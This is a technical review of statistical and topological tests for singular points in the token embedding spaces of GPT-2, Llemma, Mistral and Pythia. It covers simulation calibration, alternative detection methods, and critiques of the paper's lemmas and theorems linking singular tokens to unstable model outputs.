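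The reach defence does not cover uneven density, because the line with a dense stretch has infinite reach. Its rejection therefore indicates neither a singularity nor high curvature. Robinson and colleagues could reply that the distribution of tokens is part of the structure they are studying, and that a sudden change in density is interesting in its own right. That is fair, but it doesn't support their conclusion about unstable outputs. A model computes its response from the positions of the tokens in the prompt, and the number of unused tokens nearby does not affect that computation.

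### Calibrating the tests by simulation

Simulation could settle most of these questions. Researchers could build artificial vocabularies from smooth shapes, run the complete procedure on them, and count the rejections, all of which would be false.

The simplest simulation would place 50,257 points evenly on a smooth shape in 768 dimensions, with a reach several times larger than the tested radii. The shape's dimension should vary between runs, for example 10, 50 and 400, because estimates of GPT-2's dimension differ widely. If the p-values are accurate and include a correction for the whole vocabulary, nearly every run will have no rejections. If the correction covers only the windows at each token, a run will have up to about 50 rejections. Several hundred rejections would mean that the t-test itself is unreliable.

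If false rejections were independent, twenty runs would be enough to measure a false-rejection rate of one in a thousand to within about 3 per cent. The authors report 12 hours per model on their desktop computer, so this would take ten days. Checking that a correction for the whole vocabulary fails only once in a thousand runs would take much longer, because thousands of runs would be needed to see more than a few failures.

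The next step would be to keep the shapes and make the density uneven. The artificial vocabulary could have the same distribution of vector lengths as GPT-2, including the hub, and a few hundred clusters the size of the groups of related words. Any increase in rejections would then be due to density. The paper could also run the test on points drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as GPT-2's embeddings. A Gaussian is a smooth density on a flat space, so if the test rejected about 68 of these points, the 68 rejections in GPT-2 would be no evidence against a manifold.

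The simulation also needs to include the choice of radii. An analyst could inspect a random sample of curves from each dataset, without knowing whether the dataset was real or artificial, and set the range of radii as the authors did. The count would then include the false rejections caused by this step.

Koulakis and Seibold have built a testbed that could supply some of the smooth shapes. It contains families of images that vary in a few controlled ways, and it measures their curvature, reach and volume from small differences between neighbouring images. One family, adapted from the dSprites dataset, shows a square, an ellipse or a heart at 16 sizes, 16 angles, and 16 horizontal and 16 vertical positions. Each shape therefore has 65,536 images, somewhat more than GPT-2 has tokens. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels, which gives it 4,096 coordinates, as many as each embedding has in the three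 larger models.

In the testbed, equal steps in size or angle do not produce equal distances between images, so the full grid covers the shape unevenly. Koulakis and Seibold provide two ways to draw a more even subset, by repeatedly choosing the image farthest from those already chosen or by sampling in proportion to volume. Running the manifold test on even and uneven samples of the same shape, whose geometry is known, would isolate the effect of density on the test's results.

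The sizes, angles and positions should be random rather than on a regular grid, because a grid has many pairs of images at exactly equal distances, which make some local slopes infinite. The heart is a better choice than the square or the ellipse. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, so their families contain duplicates.

An experiment in the same paper shows how hard it is to recover geometry from points alone. Koulakis and Seibold tested a general curvature estimator by Sritharan and colleagues on spheres of two to four dimensions, a hyperboloid and a torus, with up to 20,000 points each. They tried 50 values for the estimator's radius and kept the best results, which requires knowing the true curvature. The estimator was still much less accurate than their own method. Their method had the advantage of using the points' arrangement on the grid,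 but a token embedding doesn't provide that information.

They did not try tests based on neighbour counts. The testbed handles only shapes with up to four or five dimensions, so it could show whether uneven density and a poorly chosen radius cause false rejections in low dimensions. Researchers would need artificial shapes with exact formulas, such as high-dimensional spheres and products of spheres, to check this for slopes in the tens or hundreds.

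## Other tests for singular points in word and token embeddings

The tests by Robinson and colleagues use the distances from a token to its neighbours but ignore the directions. Several other methods also use the neighbours' arrangement, so they could provide an independent check on the flagged tokens. No published study appears to have applied any of them to the four models' token embeddings.

There are three main alternatives to the test by Fefferman and colleagues. *Topology of Word Embeddings* (Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius, 2020) looks for words that join several otherwise separate regions. *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales* (von Rohrscheidt and Rieck, 2022) compares the holes in a point's neighbourhood with those in a flat neighbourhood. *HADES* (Lim, Oberhauser and Nanda, 2023) tests whether a point's neighbours fill a flat disc evenly.

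| Method | What it measures | p-value per point | Cost | Known use on words or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues | Change in local slope | Yes | Proportional to latent dimension | Tokens of four models |
| Fefferman and colleagues | Mean squared distance to a manifold | No | Exponential in the number of points | None |
| Jakubowski and colleagues | Spread of directions to neighbours | No | Proportional to latent dimension | Word vectors |
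| von Rohrscheidt and Rieck | Difference in holes from a flat neighbourhood | No | Exponential in the manifold's dimension | None |
| Lim and colleagues | Difference from an evenly filled disc | Yes | Proportional to latent dimension | None |

### A single answer for the whole vocabulary

Fefferman and colleagues' test gives one answer for a whole dataset, with no p-value. The data must first fit inside a ball of radius 1. Up to constant factors that depend only on the manifold's dimension d, the number of points needed is

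n = [N ln⁴(N/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ε², where N = V [1/τ^d + 1/(ετ)^(d/2)].

Here V and τ are the limits on volume and reach, ε is the tolerated mean squared distance from the manifold, and δ is the accepted probability of a wrong answer. The latent dimension does not appear, so the test needs no more points in 4096 dimensions than in 768.

The test needs an enormous number of points in either case. For a two-dimensional sphere of radius 0.5 with ε = 0.01, the formula requires about 10¹¹ points if the unspecified constants are 1, which is about two million times the size of GPT-2's vocabulary. The number of arithmetic operations also grows exponentially with n. These are worst-case guarantees, so easier data might need far fewer points. But the test would be impractical even if the constants were known, unless they are extremely small.

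The test also could not detect irregularity confined to a few tokens. Two points in a ball of radius 1 are at most 2 apart, so 68 of GPT-2's tokens could add at most 0.005 to the mean squared distance, however irregular their positions.

*Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) takes a more practical approach. It allows for several manifolds, divides the data into pieces at different scales and approximates each piece with a flat one.

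### Pinched manifolds and word meanings

Jakubowski and colleagues imagine a space of meanings in which "mole" has one point for the birthmark and another for the spy. A word embedding has only one point for "mole", so the two points must be glued together. Even if the space of meanings is a manifold, this gluing produces a pinched manifold, with a singularity at each word that has several meanings. Removing such a point splits its neighbourhood into one piece for each meaning.

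Their score, called topological polysemy, is an attempt to detect these pieces:

1. Scale every word vector to length 1.
2. Find the word's n nearest neighbours, leaving out the word itself.
3. Replace each neighbour with its direction from the word, which is a point on a unit sphere.
4. Grow balls around these points and record the size at which each pair of separate groups merges.
5. Add up the recorded sizes and halve the total.

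The score has no null hypothesis and does not give a p-value for a word. It needs only the distances among a few dozen directions, so it would take little computation for embeddings with 4096 coordinates.

Jakubowski and colleagues trained word vectors with fastText, a method that gives each word one fixed vector. The training text came from SemEval-2010, a competition in distinguishing word meanings, and contained 65 million occurrences of 127,151 different words. They compared the scores with the competition's reference counts of meanings for its 100 target words, and with the number of entries each word had in the lexical database WordNet, which covered 62,049 of the words.

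| Neighbours | Correlation, 100 target words | Correlation, 62,049 WordNet words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.001 | 0.122 |
| 40 | 0.411 | 0.096 |
| 50 | 0.424 | 0.085 |
| 60 | 0.414 | 0.076 |
| 100 | 0.333 | 0.055 |

The correlation of 0.424 means the score accounts for about 18 per cent of the variance in the number of meanings. With only 100 words, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.25 to 0.57. On WordNet the score accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variance at the same neighbourhood size. Jakubowski and colleagues suggest that their training text was too small to give good vectors for most words, and that WordNet separates meanings too finely. Both explanations are plausible, but at the neighbourhood size that works best for WordNet, the score has no correlation with the number of meanings for the target words. This is hard to explain if both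 columns measure the same effect.

All 100 target words have several meanings, so the stronger correlation also doesn't show that the score can separate ambiguous words from unambiguous ones. Word frequency probably doesn't explain the correlation, because the score is almost unrelated to frequency.

Local dimension could be a more serious problem. The sizes in step 4 correspond to the links in the shortest network joining all the directions. If each of k meanings contributes a piece of dimension d, the network's total length grows only like k^(1/(d−1)) for large samples. With ten-dimensional pieces, a second meaning raises the score by about 8 per cent. A higher dimension also raises the score, so a high score may have nothing to do with meaning. The published scores do lie close together, with 29.0 for "house", which has 14 meanings, and 26.7 for "reap", which has two.

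Jakubowski and colleagues also attempted the competition's task. They clustered each target word's neighbours and used the clusters to sort 8,915 passages by meaning. Their best version ranked second among the methods they compared. But it used 5,000 neighbours per word, about 4 per cent of the vocabulary, so its success is weak evidence about the structure immediately around a word.

In *Local Homology of Word Embeddings*, Temčinas (2018) had already looked for traces of multiple meanings in two sets of pre-trained 300-dimensional word vectors. The holes and separate pieces around some words, such as "bank", reflected their different meanings. Temčinas also tried to divide the words into manifold-like pieces, but this was less successful because very few words were grouped together.

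### Comparing a neighbourhood with a flat annulus

Von Rohrscheidt and Rieck examine the points whose distance from a given point lies between two radii. On a smooth surface these points form a ring, and in a three-dimensional manifold they form a hollow shell. In a d-dimensional manifold, they surround a hole of dimension d − 1. Around a pinch point, they form several rings or shells.

Von Rohrscheidt and Rieck find the holes by connecting points at gradually increasing distances and recording when each hole appears and disappears. They repeat this with the same number of random points from a flat annulus of dimension d. Euclidicity is the difference between the two records, averaged over many pairs of radii. A low score indicates a nearly flat neighbourhood. The score has no p-value, although one could estimate it by generating many flat samples and counting how often they differ from each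 other by as much.

In tests on two spheres joined at a single point, the junction scored clearly higher than 50 random comparison points in two, three and four dimensions. Von Rohrscheidt and Rieck raised the sample size from 20,000 points in two dimensions to 2 million in four to keep the samples dense enough.

The method would be much harder to apply to token embeddings, mainly because of the dimension d of the manifold. The number of coordinates matters less, because the method needs only distances. A hole of dimension d − 1 requires at least 2d points in the network that the method builds. With the suggested 50 neighbours, no such hole can exist when d is above 25, and the score becomes meaningless. If d is 53, the local slope at the token "#" in GPT-2, the method would need at least 106 neighbours. According to Lim and colleagues, the worst-case amount of computation for k neighbours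 grows like k^(3d+3), which would be infeasible at that dimension.

Von Rohrscheidt and Rieck applied the score to images and to measurements of cells, but not to words. They also trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The images it misclassified had an average normalised score of 0.39, compared with 0.33 for those it classified correctly. The difference was statistically significant, but unusual handwriting could cause both the irregular neighbourhoods and the mistakes.

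### Comparing a neighbourhood with a flat disc

HADES comes closest to a replacement for the neighbour-counting tests. Its null hypothesis is that the points around a given point are a uniform sample from a flat disc. The program uses principal component analysis to choose the disc's dimension and project the neighbourhood onto that number of dimensions. It then uses the maximum mean discrepancy to measure how much the distribution of the projected points differs from a uniform distribution on the disc. It estimates the p-value from simulated samples of the disc and extrapolates when the value is too small to simulate.

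The computation HADES requires is proportional to the number of coordinates, so 4096 dimensions are manageable. Lim and colleagues ran HADES on 6,040 arrangements of the molecule cyclo-octane, each described by 24 coordinates. Earlier work had shown that these arrangements form a sphere and a Klein bottle (a closed surface with no inside or outside) that meet in two circles. HADES found both circles in about five seconds, while an earlier topological method took several hours.

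Lim and colleagues also tested HADES on solid balls, intersecting spheres and intersecting discs of up to ten dimensions. In every case, a point near a singularity had at least an 89 per cent chance of receiving a higher score than a point further away. Their theorem guarantees that, given enough points, HADES correctly detects singularities where two smooth manifolds of the same dimension cross at an angle. It does not cover changes of dimension, which the neighbour-counting tests are designed to detect.

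HADES also has a stricter null hypothesis than the fiber bundle test, because it treats the edge of a solid ball as singular, whereas a fiber bundle may have edges. Uneven density can cause HADES to reject the null hypothesis, as it can in the neighbour-counting tests.

To test a whole dataset, Lim and colleagues divide the share of p-values below a threshold by that threshold, and take the largest ratio over several thresholds. On a manifold, the ratio should be near 1. With 8,000 points per shape, the largest ratio completely separated their artificial manifolds from their artificial shapes with singularities. For Robinson and colleagues' GPT-2 results, the ratio is 1.35 at a threshold of 0.001, if their p-values are uncorrected.

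The HADES code is public (Lim, 2023, *Geometric and Topological Inference from Random Samples*), but its default settings would not suit a vocabulary. HADES automatically tries radii from 1.5 to 5 times a starting value. At a log-log slope of 53, a radius 1.5 times as large would contain about two billion times as many neighbours. Using a fixed number of neighbours, such as the 200 that Lim and colleagues used for images, would avoid this.

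A harder problem is choosing the dimension of the disc. In GPT-2 medium, Lee and colleagues needed more than 500 directions to explain 95 per cent of the variance around typical tokens. Neighbour counts in a uniform 500-dimensional disc have a slope of 500, far above the 41 that Quemy found for the median GPT-2 token without the hub of short vectors. If this mismatch also appears among a token's 200 nearest neighbours, HADES might reject nearly every token. Rejecting the flagged tokens would then provide no evidence that they are special.

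### What a sample can reveal about mixed dimensions

Some of these difficulties would remain with any method. In *A theory of stratification learning*, Aamari and Berenfeld (2024) studied samples from mixtures of smooth manifolds with different dimensions. The manifolds may cross or contain one another, and the reach may be zero, but there are limits on curvature, volume and density. They showed that no method can reliably estimate the dimension at a particular point for all such mixtures, however large the sample. For example, if a curve lies inside a surface, points drawn from the surface very near the curve are indistinguishable from points drawn from the curve.

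With enough points, however, their algorithm finds the correct set of dimensions with high probability. It also assigns the correct dimension to points that are not too close to a manifold of lower dimension. For two manifolds with dimensions d₁ < d₂, the expected share of misassigned points is at most of the order of

(log n / n)^(2(d₂ − d₁)/d₁).

If we ignore constants, 50,257 points give 18 per cent for dimensions 10 and 11, but less than one in ten million for dimensions 10 and 20. Large differences in dimension are therefore much easier to find than small ones.

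But this guarantee requires far more points than a vocabulary contains. The algorithm looks for groups of points that lie in a thin slab, starting with lines and adding one dimension at a time. For a ten-dimensional manifold and GPT-2's vocabulary, the theorem's slabs would be more than 200 times as wide as the smallest permitted radius of curvature, even with the unspecified constants set to 1. That is too wide to isolate a nearly flat neighbourhood. The search would also take on the order of 10¹⁰ steps per token. Nothing in the paper suggests that anyone has tried the algorithm on words.

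Another difficulty with the idea of a singular token is that singularities take up no volume, so a random sample has zero probability of containing one, as Lim and colleagues point out. In their trials they therefore labelled a point singular if it lay within half the neighbourhood radius of a singularity. Training could still place an ambiguous token exactly at a junction, as the explanation based on multiple meanings implies, but then the tokens would not be the kind of random sample from the token subspace that the tests assume.

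### Whether the methods should agree

Even with unlimited data, the methods would not all flag the same tokens. Suppose two flat pieces of dimension d meet at right angles at a single token. The number of neighbours within any radius of that token is double that of one piece, so the local slope is still d and the neighbour-counting tests cannot detect the singularity. HADES can detect it because the two pieces together span 2d dimensions but fill very little of a disc of that dimension.

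For a token on one piece at some distance from the pinch, the slope changes as it does for the two parallel sheets described earlier: it jumps in two dimensions but barely rises in ten. The neighbour-counting tests would therefore miss most pinches in high dimensions, and in low dimensions they would flag the neighbours of an ambiguous word instead of the word itself. This weakens the link that Robinson and colleagues draw between their rejections and the work of Jakubowski and colleagues. An ambiguous token could still fail the neighbour-counting tests if its meanings belonged to pieces of different dimensions.

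The later studies by Quemy and by Curry and colleagues do not provide an independent check, because both reused Robinson and colleagues' methods.

Researchers could compare the two methods directly, with little compute, by calculating topological polysemy for all of GPT-2's tokens and counting how many of the 68 entries on the manifold test's list fall in the highest-scoring 1 per cent. About 0.7 would fall there by chance on average, and four or more would do so only about once in 190 trials. The comparison should match tokens by frequency and vector length, because either could affect both methods. The polysemy score discards the distances from a token to its neighbours, and the neighbour-counting tests use only those distances, so more overlap than chance would be informative. A lack of overlap would be less informative, because the two methods are sensitive to different kinds of singularity.

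## The mathematical argument that singular tokens affect outputs

Robinson and colleagues predict less stable responses to prompts that contain flagged tokens, and the earlier text of their paper gives a three-step mathematical argument for this. First, a longer context does not permanently remove the singularities of the token subspace. Second, under certain conditions the singularities carry over into the model's output. Third, this makes the output unstable. The first two steps need corrections but are true in some form, while the third does not follow from them.

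### Lemma 1 and longer prompts

Robinson and colleagues use a lemma about products of spaces to answer the objection that context resolves a token's ambiguity, as when "bank" follows "river". The product X × Y consists of all pairs with one point from each space, so a line times a line is a plane. A sequence of w tokens is a point in T^w, the product of w copies of the token subspace T. Lemma 1 states that if X and X × Y are both manifolds, then Y is a manifold too.

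Suppose that T is not a manifold. The space of two-token sequences, T², might still be one. If it is, then T³ is not, because the lemma with X = T² and Y = T would otherwise make T a manifold. T⁴ = T² × T² is again a manifold, and T⁵ is not. So at best every other sequence length gives a manifold, and for any length there is a longer one with singularities.

This does not fully answer the objection, because T^w contains only the embeddings looked up from the table, before the model has processed them. "River bank" and "savings bank" are different points of T², and a function can give them different outputs whether or not T² has a singularity nearby. The lemma does not cover the transformer layers, which disambiguate "bank".

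### The dogbone space

The lemma is also false as stated. Bing (1958), in *The Cartesian Product of a Certain Nonmanifold and a Line Is E4*, gives a counterexample now known as the dogbone space. Its construction starts with a solid double torus, a doughnut with two holes. Inside it are four thinner double tori, hooked around one another. Each of these contains four more in the same arrangement, and so on without end. The points that lie inside a torus at every stage form infinitely many separate arcs. Shrinking each arc to a point turns three-dimensional space into the dogbone space, B.

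The arcs are so entangled that any sphere separating two of them must touch an arc. B is not a manifold, but Bing proved that B times a line is four-dimensional Euclidean space, since the extra dimension leaves room to unhook the tori. So if X is the line and Y is B, then X and X × Y are manifolds but Y is not.

The lemma would still be false if it were restricted to compact spaces, as the theorems about T are. Bing also showed that adding a point at infinity to B and multiplying the result by a circle gives the same space as multiplying a three-dimensional sphere by a circle.

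The proof wrongly calls the projection from X × Y onto Y a submersion. A submersion is a smooth map between smooth manifolds, so this step assumes that Y is a manifold, which is what the proof is meant to show.

If a token subspace were shaped like B, context would remove nearly all of its singularities. Away from the collapsed arcs, B looks like ordinary three-dimensional space. A sequence with one singular token and one regular token therefore has a neighbourhood like a piece of B times a piece of Euclidean space, which is a manifold by Bing's theorem. The same is true with any number of singular tokens, as long as at least one token is regular. The example shows that the type of singularity matters, although nobody has suggested that language models contain dogbone spaces.

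### Singularities that context cannot remove

A change of dimension persists in longer sequences. For the line attached to a sphere, a sequence of w tokens at regular points, with k on the line and the others on the sphere, has a neighbourhood of dimension k + 2(w − k). If one token is at the junction, it can be moved slightly onto the line or slightly onto the sphere, and the neighbourhood of the resulting sequence has one more dimension in the second case. Both resulting sequences can be arbitrarily close to the original, so the original cannot have a Euclidean neighbourhood. This argument works for every w, not just every other value, and the neighbour-counting tests are designed to detect changes of dimension.

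Lemma 1 does not apply to cusps, because bending and stretching can flatten them. But a smooth version of the lemma is true, and it covers them. Choose fixed tokens a₂ to a_w, and consider the map

(t₁, t₂, …, t_w) → (t₁, a₂, …, a_w).

This map is smooth, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. By a standard theorem, the image of such a map on a smooth manifold is a smooth manifold. Here the image is a copy of T, so if T is not smooth within the latent space, T^w is not smooth for any w. The paper's conclusion about context is therefore correct for smooth manifolds, and a stronger conclusion also holds.

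### Theorem 2

The second step concerns the model's output. Let w be the size of the context window, meaning the number of tokens the model can take in at once, and let m be the number of output tokens that an observer collects. The theorem also needs a bounding manifold Z, a smooth manifold that contains all of T, and d is its dimension. Theorem 2 states that if

m > 2wd/ℓ and m ≤ w,

then a generic set of transformers gives a topological embedding of T^w into the output. A topological embedding is a one-to-one map that is continuous in both directions, so a place where the dimension changes is still one in the output.

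For Mistral, the median dimension at small radii gives d = 48, and w and ℓ are both 4096. Then 2wd/ℓ is 96, and the observer needs at least 97 output tokens. That is well under 4096, so Mistral qualifies. Robinson and colleagues do the same calculation for each model, with the median dimensions at small and large radii:

| Model | ℓ | w | d (small, large) | Minimum m (small, large) | Qualifies (small, large) |
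|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 1024 | 389, 14 | 1038, 38 | No, yes |
| Llemma 7B | 4096 | 4096 | 4096, 11 | 8193, 23 | No, yes |
| Mistral 7B | 4096 | 4096 | 48, 6 | 97, 13 | Yes, yes |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4096 | 4096 | 108, 5 | 217, 11 | Yes, yes |

Window size does not affect which models qualify, because w cancels out and a suitable m exists exactly when 2d is less than ℓ. If Pythia's window were 2,048 tokens, the minimum would fall from 217 to 109, but Pythia would still qualify. GPT-2 narrowly fails at small radii, where d is 389, because 2d is then 778 and ℓ is only 768.

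The values of d are a bigger problem. Z must contain the whole token subspace, so it needs at least as many dimensions as the largest piece of T, and half of the tokens have dimension estimates above the median. Using the upper quartiles at small radii (220 for Mistral and 235 for Pythia) raises the minimum output to 441 and 471 tokens. Both models still qualify, but a quarter of their tokens have higher estimates.

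A singular shape can also require a bounding manifold with far more dimensions than any of its pieces. For example, 100 line segments that leave one point in mutually perpendicular directions form a star. Each segment is one-dimensional, and the local slope at the centre is 1, but a smooth manifold that contains the star must extend in all 100 directions there, so it has at least 100 dimensions. Neighbour counts therefore put no upper limit on d at singular tokens, the ones the theorem is meant for.

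### Recovering the token subspace from responses

Theorem 2 relies on an earlier result in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025), where Robinson, Dey and Kushner aimed to reconstruct a model's hidden embedding table from its responses. The researcher clears the context, sends a fixed opening followed by one token, and records probabilities at each position of the response. These probabilities become the token's new coordinates, and repeating the procedure for every token produces a new table. The idea comes from Floris Takens, who showed in 1981 how to reconstruct the long-run behaviour of a dynamical system from successive measurements of its output.

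Suppose that the researcher records q numbers at each of m response positions, and that the token varies over a manifold Z of dimension d. The theorem requires

2d < m × min(q, ℓ) ≤ w × min(q, ℓ).

If this holds, then for generic measurements and a generic model, the map from Z to the responses is smooth and one-to-one, and its derivative sends no nonzero tangent vector to zero. When Z is compact, the map is therefore an embedding.

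Counting dimensions explains the factor of 2. A pair of different tokens is described by 2d numbers. If q is at most ℓ, the two tokens get the same response only if mq equations hold, and when mq is greater than 2d, there are more equations than unknowns and usually no solution. Similarly, a pair of points on a loop of string is described by two numbers. The string's shadow on a wall often crosses itself because two points meet there when two equations hold, but the string itself usually doesn't because meeting in space requires three. The published version, *Probing the Topology of the Space of Tokens with Structured Prompts* (2025), relates the condition to Whitney's embedding theorem, which uses the same inequality for smooth maps into Euclidean space.

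The second part of the condition, m ≤ w, keeps the varying token in the window. In the theorem's model of text generation, each new token pushes out the oldest one. The varying token comes last in the prompt, so it stays for w steps.

### What "generic" means

In this theorem, a property is generic if it holds on a residual set, the intersection of countably many open and dense sets of functions. Any smooth function therefore has functions with the property arbitrarily close to it. For example, a model that ignores its input gives every token the same response, but a tiny change to the function can make the responses differ.

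A generic property, meaning one that holds on a residual set, can still have probability zero. For example, the Liouville numbers, which fractions approximate exceptionally well, form a residual set of real numbers, but a number drawn at random from an interval has zero probability of being one.

The theorem also covers all smooth functions, whereas transformers with a given architecture form a much smaller family with a finite number of weights. That entire family could lie outside the residual set, so the cited result does not establish Theorem 2's claim about "a generic set of transformers". Two tokens probably do get at least slightly different responses in most trained models, but this is a reasonable expectation about training, which the theorem does not prove.

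### The Llemma experiment

Robinson, Dey and Kushner tried the method on Llemma, whose public embedding table gave them something to compare the results with. They prompted the model with each of its 32,016 tokens, preceded only by the start token that Llemma requires, and recorded the responses in three ways:

- the three highest probabilities at each of 30 positions, ignoring which tokens they belonged to
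- the probabilities of all 32,016 tokens, combined over 30 positions
- the probabilities of all 32,016 tokens at the first position

Checking whether two spaces are topologically equivalent is extremely difficult, so they compared only the local dimensions. In a sample of 200 tokens, half drawn at random and half with known dimensions below 5, all three methods reproduced the difference between the two groups. Their estimates were somewhat biased and varied more than those from the original table. Over the whole vocabulary, the first method gave dimensions close to the table's large-radius values. Tokens with almost no neighbours in the table also had lower dimensions than the rest, although their estimates moved towards the overall median of about 10.

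The results are evidence that Llemma's responses reflect the arrangement of its token embeddings. The authors conclude that nearby tokens get similar responses, which is a form of stability.

The experiment gives much less support to the claim that singularities reach the output. For the token "}" at the start of a word, the volume curve from the embedding table has corners, a possible sign of irregularity. *Probing the Topology of the Space of Tokens with Structured Prompts* reports that such features "are not clearly visible" in the curves from the responses. The paper therefore assigns each token a single dimension and suggests that the small-radius structure is mostly noise with little effect on responses. A topological embedding could still preserve that structure at distances too small to detect, but an irregularity that is hard to see in 30 positions of output is a weak explanation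 for unstable answers.

The value of d is also a problem. The preprint uses 28 and the published version 29, both based on the 2024 finding that every piece of Llemma's token subspace has at most 14 dimensions. The published version argues that such a shape fits into a 29-dimensional Euclidean space. This is not enough, because the star fits into a plane if one bends its arms, yet within the latent space it still needs a bounding manifold of 100 dimensions. The limit of 14 also leaves out Llemma's much higher dimensions at small radii. The first recording method produces 90 numbers per token, so the theorem covers it only if d is at most 44.

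### From one token to a whole prompt

In the structured-prompt theorem, only the last token varies. Theorem 2 lets every token in a full window vary, and its proof is presented as an easy extension, with wd in place of d. But in a full window, the first token drops out once the model produces one output token. If two prompts differ only in their first token and lead to the same first output token, all their later outputs are also the same.

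For example, let T be a curve, so d = 1, and let w = 3 and ℓ = 3. Theorem 2 then requires three output tokens, which the window allows. A pair of prompts that differ only in the first token has four free numbers, one for each of the two first tokens and the two shared tokens. The first outputs are vectors of three numbers, so they match if three equations hold. Because there are more free numbers than equations, some models have matching pairs that no small change to the model can remove. The models without such pairs are therefore not generic, and Theorem 2 is false in this case.

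The Mistral calculation has the same problem on a larger scale. With d = 48, a pair of full-length prompts that differ only in the first token has 48 × 4,097 = 196,656 free numbers, but there are only 4,096 equations. The other models also have far more free numbers than equations, even with their large-radius dimensions.

Shorter prompts avoid the problem. If only the last k tokens vary, all of them stay in the window for w − k + 1 outputs. The dimension count then works whenever

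2kd/ℓ < m ≤ w − k + 1.

A 100-token prompt to Mistral would need only three output positions. Even the models that fail in the paper's table would qualify under this version for short enough prompts. Using their small-radius dimensions, the limit would be 509 tokens for GPT-2 and 1,365 for Llemma. If the estimates of d are right, the case for singularities carrying over is stronger for ordinary prompts than for full windows.

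The theorem feeds each output vector back into the window, but a real language model chooses a single token and feeds back that token's embedding. This choice is usually random and discards most of the information in the vector. Without feedback, only the first output position counts, so m is 1 and the condition becomes 2kd < ℓ. Mistral would then meet it for up to 42 varying tokens.

### From singularity to instability

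The output is not necessarily unstable, even if an embedding carries the singularities into it. A topological embedding preserves dimension and connections but not distances or angles. For example, the curve (t², t³) has a cusp at t = 0, but taking the cube root of the second coordinate turns it into the smooth parabola (t², t). This map is one-to-one and continuous in both directions, so an embedding of the kind described in Theorem 2 can remove a cusp.

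The structured-prompt theorem gives a smooth embedding of Z, which is stronger. Such an embedding cannot remove a cusp, because the cube root has infinite slope at zero. But it can still stretch or shrink distances. On a compact Z, there are positive constants c and C such that

c × (input distance) ≤ output distance ≤ C × (input distance).

C limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. The theorem does not specify how large C is, and the inequality has the same form whether T is smooth or singular.

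For a small change v in the prompt's embedding vectors, the output changes by approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian matrix of the model at that prompt. J depends on the weights and the prompt, not on the shape of T. For example, a model that divides every coordinate by 10 is stable even where a line meets a sphere, and one that multiplies every coordinate by 1,000 is sensitive even on a flat plane. Robinson and colleagues point out that transformers act on the whole latent space, which is Euclidean, but add that a language model really uses only the token subspace. However, restricting a smooth function to fewer inputs cannot make it more sensitive.

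The same responses are compatible with any arrangement of the table that keeps tokens distinct. Let f be the function that a model's layers compute, and let φ be a smooth map of the latent space onto itself with a smooth inverse. If we move every token from x to φ(x) and replace f with a function that applies the inverse of φ to each embedding and then applies f, the new model gives the same output probabilities for every prompt. In two or more dimensions, φ can move any finite set of distinct points to any other distinct positions, such as positions spread evenly over a sphere. The tests could therefore flag tokens in the first table and none in the second, even though the models behave identically. A practical transformer might not be able to compute the inverse of φ, but the example shows that a conclusion about responses needs a premise about the layers as well as the table.

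The authors also predict several kinds of instability, including highly variable outputs when a user repeats a prompt that contains an irregular token. But repeating a prompt does not change the input, so the layers compute the same probabilities each time. The variation comes from random sampling of tokens, and its size depends on how evenly the probabilities are spread.

Another prediction concerns two prompts with the same meaning. Replacing a word with a synonym moves the input from one token to another, possibly distant one. The structure immediately around either token does not determine how much the output changes over that distance.

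They also expect Llemma and Mistral to respond very differently to the same prompt because different tokens are irregular in each, even apart from their transformer layers. The rearranged table is a counterexample to this reasoning, since two models with completely different tables can give identical responses.

For high curvature without a singularity, the authors cite the instability of interpolation and extrapolation. This is a problem for methods that follow the shape of the data. On a curve with radius of curvature R, continuing in a straight line for a short distance s misses the curve by about s²/(2R), and a researcher who moves along an estimated manifold from one token to another could make this error. But the model evaluates a function at each token's exact coordinates, so it does not need to estimate the manifold.

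### How training could provide the link

The missing premise about the layers may follow from training. Suppose two tokens are a distance δ apart, and in some context the model must give outputs for them that differ by D. Then somewhere on the straight line between the tokens, the output has to change at a rate of at least D/δ. If two unrelated parts of the token subspace pass very close together, the model therefore has to be sensitive in the gap between them. This fits the authors' view that a small reach matters even without a singularity.

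However, the sensitivity here comes from tokens that are close together but have different uses. Such tokens can lie on a flat sheet, where the tests should not reject. A singularity also need not cause this sensitivity, because the outputs can agree where two pieces meet and diverge gradually along them. The distance to the nearest token with a different use would predict instability more directly than the p-value of a manifold test.

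A token with several meanings could also make the response sensitive to the surrounding words, though not necessarily to small changes in the token's own embedding. The layers have to use those words to select a meaning, so changing one of them may have a large effect.

Robinson and colleagues also point to the last step of text generation, where the model turns its final vector back into a token. The model takes the inner product of that vector with each token's output vector and converts the results into probabilities. They suggest that small changes in the latent space could make this projection unstable.

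The choice of a token can be discontinuous, which is the most plausible way for a smooth function to produce unstable text. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 50.5 and 49.5 per cent, a tiny change in those probabilities can reverse their order. A model that always picks the most likely token will then write a different one, and the rest of the response may diverge because the new token becomes part of the context.

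But it requires a near-tie between two tokens, which depends on the whole prompt. A crowded neighbourhood does not necessarily make near-ties more fragile. If z is the final vector and u₁ and u₂ are the output vectors of two tokens, the distance from z to the boundary where their scores are equal is

|z · (u₁ − u₂)| / |u₁ − u₂|.

Moving the two output vectors closer together without changing the direction between them reduces the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the distance to the boundary stays the same. But more tokens in the region create more boundaries, which could make a change of token more likely.

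This explanation also depends on which vectors the model uses for the last step. Some models reuse the input embedding table, so any irregularity in that table also appears in the last step. Others learn a separate output table, and the published tests cover only the input table.

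## Evidence on whether singular tokens make outputs unstable

The mathematics does not establish that singular tokens make outputs unstable, so the claim has to be tested experimentally. In the conference abstract, Robinson and colleagues predict that if two prompts have the same meaning but only one contains a flagged token, the response to that prompt "will likely exhibit less stability than the other". They are more cautious on their poster, where they write that irregular tokens "may result in instabilities".

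### Three kinds of instability

In the earlier text, Robinson and colleagues apply the idea of instability to repeated runs of the same prompt, small changes in wording, and differences between models.

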